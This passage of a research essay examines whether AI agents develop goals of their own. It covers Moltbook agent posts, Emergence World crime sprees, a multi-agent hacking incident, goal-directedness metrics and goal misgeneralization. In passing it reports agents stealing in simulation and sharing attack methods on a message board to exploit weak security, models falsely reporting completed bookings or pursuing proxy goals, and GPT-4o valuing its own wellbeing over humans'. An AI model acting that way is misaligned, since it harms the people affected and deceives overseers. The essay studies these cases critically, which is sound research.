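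Li tried to separate the agents' own posts from posts that people had prompted. Agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more according to Li, to read the site and perhaps post. A person can also tell an agent to post at any time. Li therefore measured how regular each agent's posts were, using the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours scores about 0.16. An agent with four half-hour gaps and a single 18-hour gap has the same average gap but scores 1.75.

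The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over two weeks. Only the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times received a score. Of these, Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% scored in between.

Li then looked for the first post on each of six topics that had spread widely, and compared how common each topic was before and after a security breach took the site offline.

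| Topic | Timing of the first poster | Fall in share of posts after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 times | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9 times | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5 times | Probably human |
| Manifestos against humanity | In between | 7.2 times | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9 times | Suggested by the site |
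| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6 times | Unclear |

The phrase "my human" can be traced to the site's instructions to agents, which suggested that they "share something you helped your human with today".

### How good is the timing evidence?

Li concludes that people were behind most of the famous posts. That may well be true, but the timing evidence for it is weak.

An agent can post irregularly without any help. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, depending on what it reads, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent must score below 0.5 to count as autonomous, so a wholly independent agent would not qualify unless it posted more than three-quarters of the times it woke. The first agent to post a manifesto against humanity scored 0.88, which is what the formula gives for an agent that posts 22% of the times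 it wakes. An agent whose owner shuts down the computer overnight could easily score above 1.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found direct evidence that irregular agents can be automated. They examined the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of a 40-day period, and 99 of them had irregular timing. These agents typically left less than four minutes between actions. The busiest performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of about a hundredth of a second, which no person could do by hand. (They counted comments as well as posts, which Li did not.)

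The finding that none of the six topics started with a clearly autonomous agent is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Li could score the first poster for only four of the topics. Since 15.3% of scored agents counted as autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time (0.847<sup>4</sup>).

Li's main evidence comes from the breach, after which every agent's owner had to log it in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But an early return shows only that an owner was paying attention, not who wrote the posts. Li also contradicts this evidence elsewhere in the paper by claiming that agents on automatic schedules came back before people did. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the dates in the paper make it about 68. Li acknowledges that the study was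 done in a hurry and may contain errors.

All six topics became less common after the restart, even talk of "my human", which Li doesn't attribute to owners' prompts. Topics on social media often fade within a week anyway.

Li has better evidence of human control over the comments. Four accounts wrote about a third of all comments in the first part of the study, posting nearly all of those comments on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Somebody was almost certainly running the accounts together, although the comments varied enough that more than one operator may have been involved.

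### Lively statistics, little conversation

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) examined whether the agents on Moltbook behaved like a society, regardless of who was prompting them. The study analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from the site's first eight months. Many of the patterns resembled those on human sites. A few posts attracted enormous attention while most attracted little, and a ten-hour-old post received new comments at about a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post.

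On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments tends to have about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook, agents gave such a post only about six times as many. Most comments on Moltbook replied directly to the original post, so reply chains stayed short. Even in discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain was typically only three comments long.

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found the same contrast in Moltbook's first three and a half days. Agents were closely connected, with an average of about three steps between any two, but 93.5% of comments received no reply, and 34.1% of messages were exact copies of other messages. Holtz points out that short paths also occur in many networks that aren't social, so they are weak evidence of conversation.

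Agents returned one another's replies about 20% of the time in Holtz's data, 3.3% in the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues and 1.1% in Li's. The figures differ partly because the studies covered different periods and used different definitions. Zerhoudi and colleagues give a range of 22% to 60% for human platforms. They also found that 91.4% of agents that started a discussion never commented in it again. Someone who wanted company, converts or an argument would usually come back to read the replies.

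The agents' instructions explain much of this behaviour. The agents regularly downloaded a checklist from Moltbook and followed it, and Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked its changes through archived copies. When the site limited posting, the agents' behaviour changed at once. Advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until the site made voting a step in the checklist. An agent that cared about the quality of discussion would have had a reason to follow the advice earlier.

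### Ruling out a human author

Before calling a group's behaviour emergent, researchers should rule out that a person produced it. A manifesto on Moltbook could have come from a person using the security flaw, an owner telling an agent what to write, the site's suggestions or an agent acting without specific instructions, and its text isn't enough to tell which. Language models write absurd announcements very well, so the deliberate absurdity of Crustafarianism's founding announcement ("63 Prophet seats remain") is weak evidence for Li's view that a machine didn't write it.

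Other studies of the site have the same problem. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not check whether all the accounts were non-human, and *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some posts may come from people imitating agents. Better evidence would come from a complete record of what each owner told each agent, or from a closed copy of the site where nobody could intervene.

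Even if an agent wrote a hostile manifesto unprompted, it might have been playing a part, since a website for AI agents is an obvious setting for a story about machines that turn against people. We would have more reason to think the agent was hostile if it kept working against people after the conversation moved on, especially where nobody would read about it.

### Simulated towns and crime sprees

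It is easier to tell where a goal came from in a simulation, because the researchers control every prompt. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 language-model characters in a small simulated town, where they organised a Valentine's Day party. The researchers had given one character the wish to hold a party, but the coordination was emergent, since nobody scripted how the invitations spread or who turned up.

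The crime sprees that made news in September 2026 took place in a larger simulation called Emergence World. According to Live Science, it has more than 40 virtual environments and feeds its agents live news and weather. Emergence, the company that built it, runs it for weeks or months and argues that ordinary tests are more like exams than observations of real life. The simulation's creators attribute the crimes to the time agents had to develop distinct personalities.

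Longer runs are sensible because a tendency that appears once a week will rarely show up in a one-hour test. But time is only one possible explanation for the crimes. In a long simulation, an agent also reads a growing record of what it and the others have done, and it may continue the story. If one agent steals and the theft enters everyone's record, later thefts become more likely even if no agent's personality has changed. Researchers could test this by erasing the record of the first theft and running the simulation again. They could also give agents an honest way to get the same thing, and if the agents still steal, survival is a poor explanation.

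### When agents share a message board

In July 2026, an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face set off a similar argument about agents outside a simulation. In *walter mitty effects in ai incident*, Rao describes the two extremes. Some people saw the start of a machine civilisation, in which hundreds of agents found one another, built institutions and sacrificed themselves for the group. Others saw an ordinary security failure, with exposed passwords and badly isolated software. The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files, so both sides could find plenty of material to support their views.

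The blogger baronca writes in *AI*, "This was not an awakening. It was coordination." On this view, the agents needed an objective, some skill, a weakly protected environment and a way to pass on what they learned, but not a commander or a shared consciousness. This is a reasonable account of how a group can act effectively, but it assumes an objective without explaining whether the agents were given it or formed it themselves.

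The agents shared what they learned on a message board. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents used attack methods that others had posted there, and might have failed without them. But the same article reports that in Anthropic's results, coordinated swarms found about as many security flaws as agents working separately, once researchers adjusted for the amount of text each generated. A large group may therefore achieve more than one agent mainly because it does more work. To show that coordination itself helps, researchers have to compare the group with separate agents that have the same resources.

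### Harm that no agent aims at

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that groups of agents may also cause accidental harm when they fail to communicate or coordinate, even if nobody misuses them. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that making each model well behaved is not enough, because safety will also depend on the world that agents share.

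Suppose five hospitals each use 100 boxes of a medicine a week, and their supplier makes 520. Each hospital has told its ordering agent never to let the medicine run out. After one late delivery, each agent orders 150 boxes to be safe. The supplier fills orders as they arrive, so three hospitals get 150 boxes and the fourth gets 70. The fifth gets none, even though there was enough for all five and each agent did what its hospital wanted.

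Testing any of these agents alone would not reveal the problem, since ordering extra stock after a late delivery is sensible. Replacing one agent with a more ethical model might not help much, because the other four would still order too much. Limiting the size of orders would solve the problem, which supports Bariach and Law's emphasis on the shared environment.

The same shortage could be deliberate. The agents might have agreed to hoard the medicine and sell it at a higher price, and so share a goal, even though their orders looked identical to those of cautious agents. The supplier could tell the two cases apart by increasing production to 750 boxes. That would fill every order and end the shortage if the agents had only been cautious, but they would order more if they had been trying to create a shortage.

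## Tests for goals in language models

Increasing the supply of medicine would distinguish cautious ordering agents from hoarders, because the two would then order different amounts. Some more general tests calculate how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. Others search a network's internal activity for the goal, or for a plan to reach it. All of these tests can be used whether or not the behaviour is emergent.

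### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation that compares two ways of predicting a system. A *device* description lists how the system reacts to each input, such as turning left at a wall. An *agent* description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best step towards it. Let *A* be the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to what the system did, and *D* the average for the device descriptions. For an observer who began by thinking the two equally likely,

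P(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

One test compared two explanations of how a triangle moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the first, the triangle was a device that could react only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it. In the second, it was an agent that was heading for one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes. The odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device when the triangle ran in circles, and over 900 to one in favour of an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach without aiming for it.

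The result can depend heavily on which descriptions the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that agents never switch goals, the odds were about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device. When they allowed agents to switch goals, the same path gave odds of about 700 trillion to one that it was an agent. The calculation also only compares the two descriptions and doesn't measure whether either is good. It gave a 92% chance that a randomly moving triangle was a device, although neither description predicted its moves well.

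A purely reactive system can still count as an agent. One part of the Go program AlphaGo picks a move from the current position without searching ahead. Describing it as a device requires listing an enormous number of weights, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. So a language model isn't necessarily a device in this sense just because it only maps text to probabilities. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

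### The mouse and the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), rather than a yes-or-no test. MEG measures how much better someone can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally often the left or the right, and can smell which. To predict the mouse from the goal of getting cheese, we have to allow for mistakes. MEG therefore uses a family of imaginary mice that choose each option with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>β*u*</sup>, where *u* is the option's expected value and β is the mouse's reliability. With β at zero, the imaginary mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the cheese more and more often. For each level of success, this is the most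 random behaviour possible, so the only assumption is the goal. The score comes from whichever imaginary mouse best predicts the real one:

MEG = max<sub>β</sub> *E*[ Σ ( log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>β</sub>(*d*) − log<sub>2</sub>(1/*n*) ) ].

Here *d* is the option the real mouse takes, *p*<sub>β</sub>(*d*) is the probability that the imaginary mouse takes it, and *n* is the number of options. The sum covers all of the mouse's decisions, and *E* is the average over its behaviour.

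If the real mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, the best imaginary mouse does too. A random guess gives each side a probability of 0.5, so the score is

0.9 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, one that finds it 80% of the time scores 0.28, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make this mouse's score negative.

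A thermostat can easily score higher than the mouse on MEG. If it decides once a minute whether to heat and always makes the choice that keeps the room comfortable, it scores 1 bit per decision, or 60 bits an hour. The formula is working correctly here, because MEG measures how much evidence there is that a system's behaviour serves an outcome, and an hour of correct decisions is a lot of evidence. MEG doesn't measure how clever or flexible the system is, or whether the goal came from the system or from the person who set the dial.

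MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a windy grid beside a cliff and enlarged its target in steps. As the target grew, a perfect agent's score for reaching it fell, because hitting a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

MEG is bad at telling means from ends. Suppose a rat presses a lever that always delivers food. A theorem in the paper implies that the rat will score at least as high for getting the lever down as for getting the food, although it presumably cares only about the food. An AI agent that collects passwords in order to finish a task could look as if it wanted passwords for their own sake. To tell the difference, someone would have to disconnect the lever from the food, or let the agent finish the task without passwords.

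The choice of outcome also matters. McGregor and colleagues proved that every behaviour fits some goal if "making exactly these movements" counts as one. MEG avoids this by letting researchers test for goals about outcomes other than the system's own actions. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. Researchers have to pick something the text affects, such as whether a customer buys a sofa, and be able to run other strategies in the same setting. If they pick the wrong outcome, a strongly goal-directed system can get a low score, so a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

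### Ability and effort

A system may score low on MEG because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (*R*<sub>actual</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>) / (*R*<sub>full</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>).

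*R*<sub>actual</sub> is the model's average result, *R*<sub>random</sub> is the average result of acting at random, and *R*<sub>full</sub> is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. For example, suppose towers built at random average 15 cm, and a model measures blocks well enough to build towers of 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, its score is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

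The models worked with three to five imaginary blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy. For a block of 8 cm, a single reading is typically out by 0.8 cm, and the average of sixteen readings by only 0.2 cm. There were four main tasks:

- *Information gathering.* Measure the blocks, then build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
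- *Cognitive effort.* Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute.* Do the same, but also build the towers move by move, while the software randomly changes a fifth of the moves and sometimes inserts a passage from Wikipedia as a distraction.
- *Combined.* Do all of this without being told the heights.

To estimate *R*<sub>full</sub>, the researchers tested each skill separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block. They then simulated how well a model with those skills would do on the whole task.

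Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, from Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash), OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies.

Most of the eight models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but did not. The researchers found that confusion from the larger task's longer text did not explain the drop.

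More skilled models don't always score higher. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a tower as instructed, but they did no better than the other models on the full plan-and-execute task, so they got lower scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its abilities.

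Everitt and colleagues describe models as unwilling to use a capability, which is one interpretation of the shortfall. Another is that developers often train models to give short answers, which could also make them stop measuring early. The calculation also assumes that models use their full ability on the small tasks. If they don't, *R*<sub>full</sub> is too low and the score is too high.

The goal in these tests comes from the prompt, so a high score shows that a model works hard at what the user asked for. The model may or may not have other goals, and Everitt and colleagues did not test for any beyond the one they gave it.

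### Games, conversations and levels of purpose

Researchers have also tested how newer models pursue a goal over many steps. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), four models played Risk, a board game about conquering territories, and the researchers searched 946 saved plans for mentions of the final goal. Gemini mentioned it in 58.5% of its plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude, 1.4% for Kimi and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Gemini mentioned the goal more often as it got closer to winning, and did so in every plan once it held 20 territories.

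Models gained 5.2 territories on average in turns where they mentioned the goal, and 4.1 in turns where they didn't. This doesn't show that mentioning the goal helps, because most of the mentions came from Gemini, so the comparison is largely between Gemini and the other models. A player who is close to winning may also gain territory more easily anyway. Deleting the goal from Gemini's plans before it moved would be a better test. GPT-5.1 could also have played to win without writing that goal down.

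Conversation gives models more opportunity to adapt. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) examined a method that organises a model's reasoning, actions and observations as one continuing process across a dialogue. In some conversations, the models adjusted their later proposals based on what they had learned from the other party. This is some evidence of plasticity, the ability to reach an outcome by different routes, though the task again supplied the outcome.

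*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to assess agents, describes the Functional Intentionality Test. Chiappetta and Mahari based the test on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. One part grades purpose. A system at level 0 only reacts, one at level 1 can restate its goal but is easily redirected, and one at level 2 keeps its goal within a single context or for a short time. The test also checks whether a system resists hostile attempts to redirect it. It matters who tries to redirect the system, because an agent that ignores a stranger but drops the task when its user tells it to may have the goal of doing what its user wants.

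### A map inside the agent

Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent that takes a wrong turn has stopped pursuing its goal or has the wrong location for it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined both the behaviour and the internal activity of one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

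The researchers compared each move with the best possible one. All of the model's moves were optimal in open grids, but only about two-thirds were optimal in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as expected if the model was responding to the goal's location rather than to a familiar layout.

Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67% of the time. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that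 the goal in the prompt didn't always override this association.

The researchers trained probes to read the content of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe was right about 70% of the time. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, which suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches must be due to chance, though, because there are only four possible moves and more than one is often good.

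To test whether the model used this map, Arghal and colleagues used activation patching, copying internal activity into one run from another in which the goal or the model was in a different place on the grid. If the model relies on that activity, its move should change. Patching a single layer at the places where the probes had detected the map had no effect. The move changed only when the researchers patched all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. By contrast, Li and colleagues could change the Othello network's moves by editing its internal representation of the board. There is therefore good evidence that GPT-OSS-20B has a map, but only weak evidence that it uses the map to choose its moves.

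In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues followed this up by testing the same model on a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. They estimated where the model believed it was from its internal activity, and which squares it valued from its choices. They then calculated how much value it lost by not making the best move given those beliefs and values. This loss fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards. The decoded position became vaguer after reasoning, so a sharper picture of its position does not explain the improvement. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall was in the way and walked into it anyway.

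The researchers' estimate of what the model valued is not very reliable. In new situations, it predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning and 29% before reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the "loss" may therefore come from errors in the estimate rather than from the model.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Its choice typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text announced a decision, the choice had almost always settled already, typically 523 tokens earlier. This is another reason not to judge an agent's goals only by whether its plans mention them. The text still clearly affects the choice, because when the researchers transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's move followed the transplanted text. Editing the model's internal activity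 during reasoning gave them much less control over its move.

### Planning ahead

Pursuing a distant outcome usually requires planning, so researchers also look for plans inside networks. Arghal and colleagues used a decoder to try to read a language model's next ten moves at once from its internal activity. After the model had reasoned, the decoder got the next move right 66% of the time. Longer plans were easier to read before the model reasoned, when the decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases.

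Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is too easy to beat. A decoder that could detect only that the goal was below and to the right could guess between those two directions each time and get all five moves right about 3% of the time. The result is therefore better evidence of a general direction than of a detailed route.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had candidate rhyming words active before it began the second line of a couplet. When they suppressed one of these words, the model wrote a line that led naturally to a different rhyme. Bush and colleagues (2025) found plans in a much smaller network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and could change the network's behaviour by editing them. Both studies show that the plans affect behaviour, which the grid-world patching did not establish.

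These results refute the idea that a language model can't look ahead because it writes one token at a time. But planning ahead does not show that a system has a goal of its own. A user asked for the poem, and the plan may have lasted only one line.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a general sign of goal-directedness instead of a particular plan. They reason that an agent rewarded in only a few situations has to look further ahead than one rewarded all the time. They define a strategy's goal-directedness by comparing how likely it is to result from two kinds of training, such as training with rare rewards and training with frequent rewards, and they train a classifier to distinguish the strategies each kind produces.

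They applied a version of this to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies using feedback on one random token in each text, some on ten tokens and some on every token. A classifier that had learned to distinguish such copies on one set of mathematics problems correctly ranked copies trained on another set by how often they had received feedback. This shows that the frequency of feedback leaves a trace in a model's activity. The trace probably has little to do with goals, because predicting one randomly chosen token doesn't require more foresight than predicting all of them.

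### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and that a different model might fit it differently.

Several of the arguments modify the story of the mouse. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse searching for cheese scores the same as one wandering about. If there is cheese, it's unclear how specifically to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food or just to stop being hungry, and all of these predict the same walk down the corridor. Adding a second mouse makes the goals harder to identify. If each mouse wants to get to the cheese first, its best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may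 be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. As each mouse reasons about the other's reasoning, the calculations soon become too long to carry out.

They also doubt that looking inside a system would help, since different systems can pursue the same goal by different means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They add that a system needn't store its goal at all, citing a study in which El-Gaby and colleagues found cells in mouse brains that tracked progress through a task without having to represent the specific goal.

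Most of these objections have good replies. The missing cheese shows that a test can fail to detect a goal, which MacDermott and colleagues accept, and the obvious remedy is to put cheese in the grid. Experiments can also narrow down the description of a goal. If the mouse walks past bread to reach cheddar but treats cheddar and mozzarella alike, its goal is cheese. Some vagueness will remain, but that does not make goals subjective, just as distance is not subjective because the distance between two cities depends on where one measures from. An experimenter can replace the second mouse with a mechanical one whose behaviour is known.

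The probe's failure shows that raw weights are hard to read, not that they lack information about which task the network learned. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two tasks call for different answers, the weights must contain this information, and a few test questions would reveal it. Most studies of language models instead probe a network's activity while it runs, which is often easier to read.

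Rajcic and Søgaard are still open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions. They also recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations. Their strongest point is that a goal-directedness score always relates to a chosen outcome and setting, so a score of 0.75 means little unless researchers specify the goal and the task.

### Why past behaviour is not enough

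The uncertainty can remain even when an observer knows an agent's goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved this for agents that always choose what they expect to work best. One of their examples is a medical AI whose goal is for patients to recover and which chooses between treatments A and B. In the patients seen so far, A works for 40% and B for 60%. The AI has these figures and prescribes B.

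Suppose the hospital then asks it to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. What the AI will do depends on what it believes about how blood pressure affects recovery, and at least two sets of beliefs fit everything anyone has observed:

| | A, patients so far | B, patients so far | A, with the new drug | B, with the new drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of beliefs | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
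| Second set of beliefs | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The AI will keep prescribing B with the first set and switch to A with the second, though its goal and past behaviour are the same in both cases. An observer who saw the switch might wrongly conclude that recovery was no longer its goal.

Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes rule out some of an agent's choices in a new situation, especially after seeing the agent in several different ones. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any choice. The same is true if the agent secretly pursues a substitute for the intended goal, such as a good test result instead of good health, and nothing is known about how the two are related. They also prove that behaviour can never show that an AI intends to be unfair, meaning that it expects a person would have done better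 or worse if they had belonged to a different group.

These results limit what we can infer from watching an agent, but experiments can reveal more. Arghal and colleagues note that an observer who can design new environments for an agent can in principle identify its goal, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent acts optimally. Language models don't act optimally, so the practical lesson is to test them in conditions like those they will work in, and to treat good behaviour elsewhere as weaker evidence.

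### Pursuing an outcome or imitating its pursuit

A language model might write "I must find another way in" because it is trying to get in, or because characters in similar stories say things like that. In familiar situations, both explanations predict the same words, so a useful test has to create a situation where they predict different behaviour.

Suppose an AI agent has to make a restaurant reservation for eight people. The table below lists four changes researchers could make and the result they would expect from each.

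| Change | If the agent is pursuing the booking | If it is imitating people who book tables |
|---|---|---|
| The host cancels the dinner halfway through | It stops looking | It tends to carry on with the usual steps |
| The restaurant has an odd booking system unlike any in the training text | It works the system out | It repeats familiar steps or reports a booking it hasn't made |
| The buttons marked "book" and "cancel" have swapped functions, and the agent knows it | It presses "cancel" | It drifts back to pressing "book" |
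| The booking disappears after the confirmation message | It checks and books again | It writes a cheerful closing message |

The first change resembles the devaluation test, which psychologists use to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. A rat that was pressing to get the food presses less, while one that was pressing out of habit keeps pressing.

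By these standards, the results for GPT-OSS-20B are mixed. Rotating the grids made no difference to the model, and it succeeded with locked doors, both of which look like pursuit of a goal. Its tendency to go for useless keys looks more like imitation, since keys matter in most games and stories. Researchers could test this by calling the key a brick and changing nothing else. If the tendency disappeared, the word was the cause. The model's response to transplanted reasoning is also some evidence against pursuit, because an agent trying to reach the exit should reject directions meant for a different position. However, the researchers forced the model to answer at once, so it had no chance to notice the mistake.

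Passing all four tests in the table would not completely rule out imitation, because a perfect imitation of a competent person would also stop looking for a restaurant table when the dinner is cancelled. On accounts that define goals by behaviour, such an imitation has the goal. Those who think a goal must also be a cause inside the system would want a further experiment, in which researchers change the network's representation of the outcome, for example from a table for eight to a table for two. If that representation is the agent's goal, the edit should change its searches, its messages and its final check. If only the next sentence changes, the edit probably changed the model's choice of words and not a goal.

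## Unplanned values and misconduct in trained models

One of the clearest cases of a trained system pursuing the wrong target comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past pits, saws and monsters and is rewarded for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still cleared the pits and dodged the monsters, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

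Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to reach an outcome other than the one its developers rewarded. During training, getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favour either goal. When the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often.

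Moving the coin was a good test because the two possible goals then led to different behaviour. It left some doubt about whether the agent had a goal or a habit, since an agent that had only learned to keep right and avoid dangers would act just like one aiming for the end of the level. A level that ended on the left would distinguish them. The same doubt applies to the findings about language models that people most often cite as emergent goals. Those findings have two more possible explanations, because language models are trained on so many stories. A model may have taken on a character in training, or the test itself may have prompted it to play one.

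### Preferences over 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have values of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. A model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent.

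They then tried to explain all of a model's answers by giving each outcome a *utility*, a number for how strongly the model favours it. Because answers vary from one try to the next, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ<sup>2</sup>. The probability that the model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>) ),

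where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time.

This formula fitted the answers of more capable models better. One sign of consistency is the absence of cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%.

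More capable models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results, weighted by probability. They valued intermediate steps according to what those steps were likely to lead to, but this effect disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. Probes could also predict the utilities from the larger models' internal activity.

"Emergent" here means that consistent preferences appear as models become more capable, although nobody explicitly programmed them. It doesn't mean a sudden jump.

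The best-known results concern human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These rates come from curves fitted to many answers. For each country, the utility of *N* lives is *a* ln *N* + *b*. If *a* is the same for both countries, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is

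*e*<sup>(*b*<sub>Japan</sub> − *b*<sub>US</sub>)/*a*</sup>.

A rate of ten to one requires the exponent to be 2.3. A strong preference between countries could produce that, but so could a weak one if *a* is small, meaning that the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices. If *a* is 0.1, the two values of *b* need to differ by 0.23. With variances of 1, such a model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 56% of the time, which is close to indifference.

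### What consistent answers can show

Other researchers have found that answers of this kind depend on how one asks. Röttger and colleagues, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), gave models a popular political quiz. The answers changed when the researchers rephrased the questions, changed how they forced the models to choose an option, or let them answer freely. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell reported similar instability across question formats in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), a study of whether surveys can measure the cultural values of language models.

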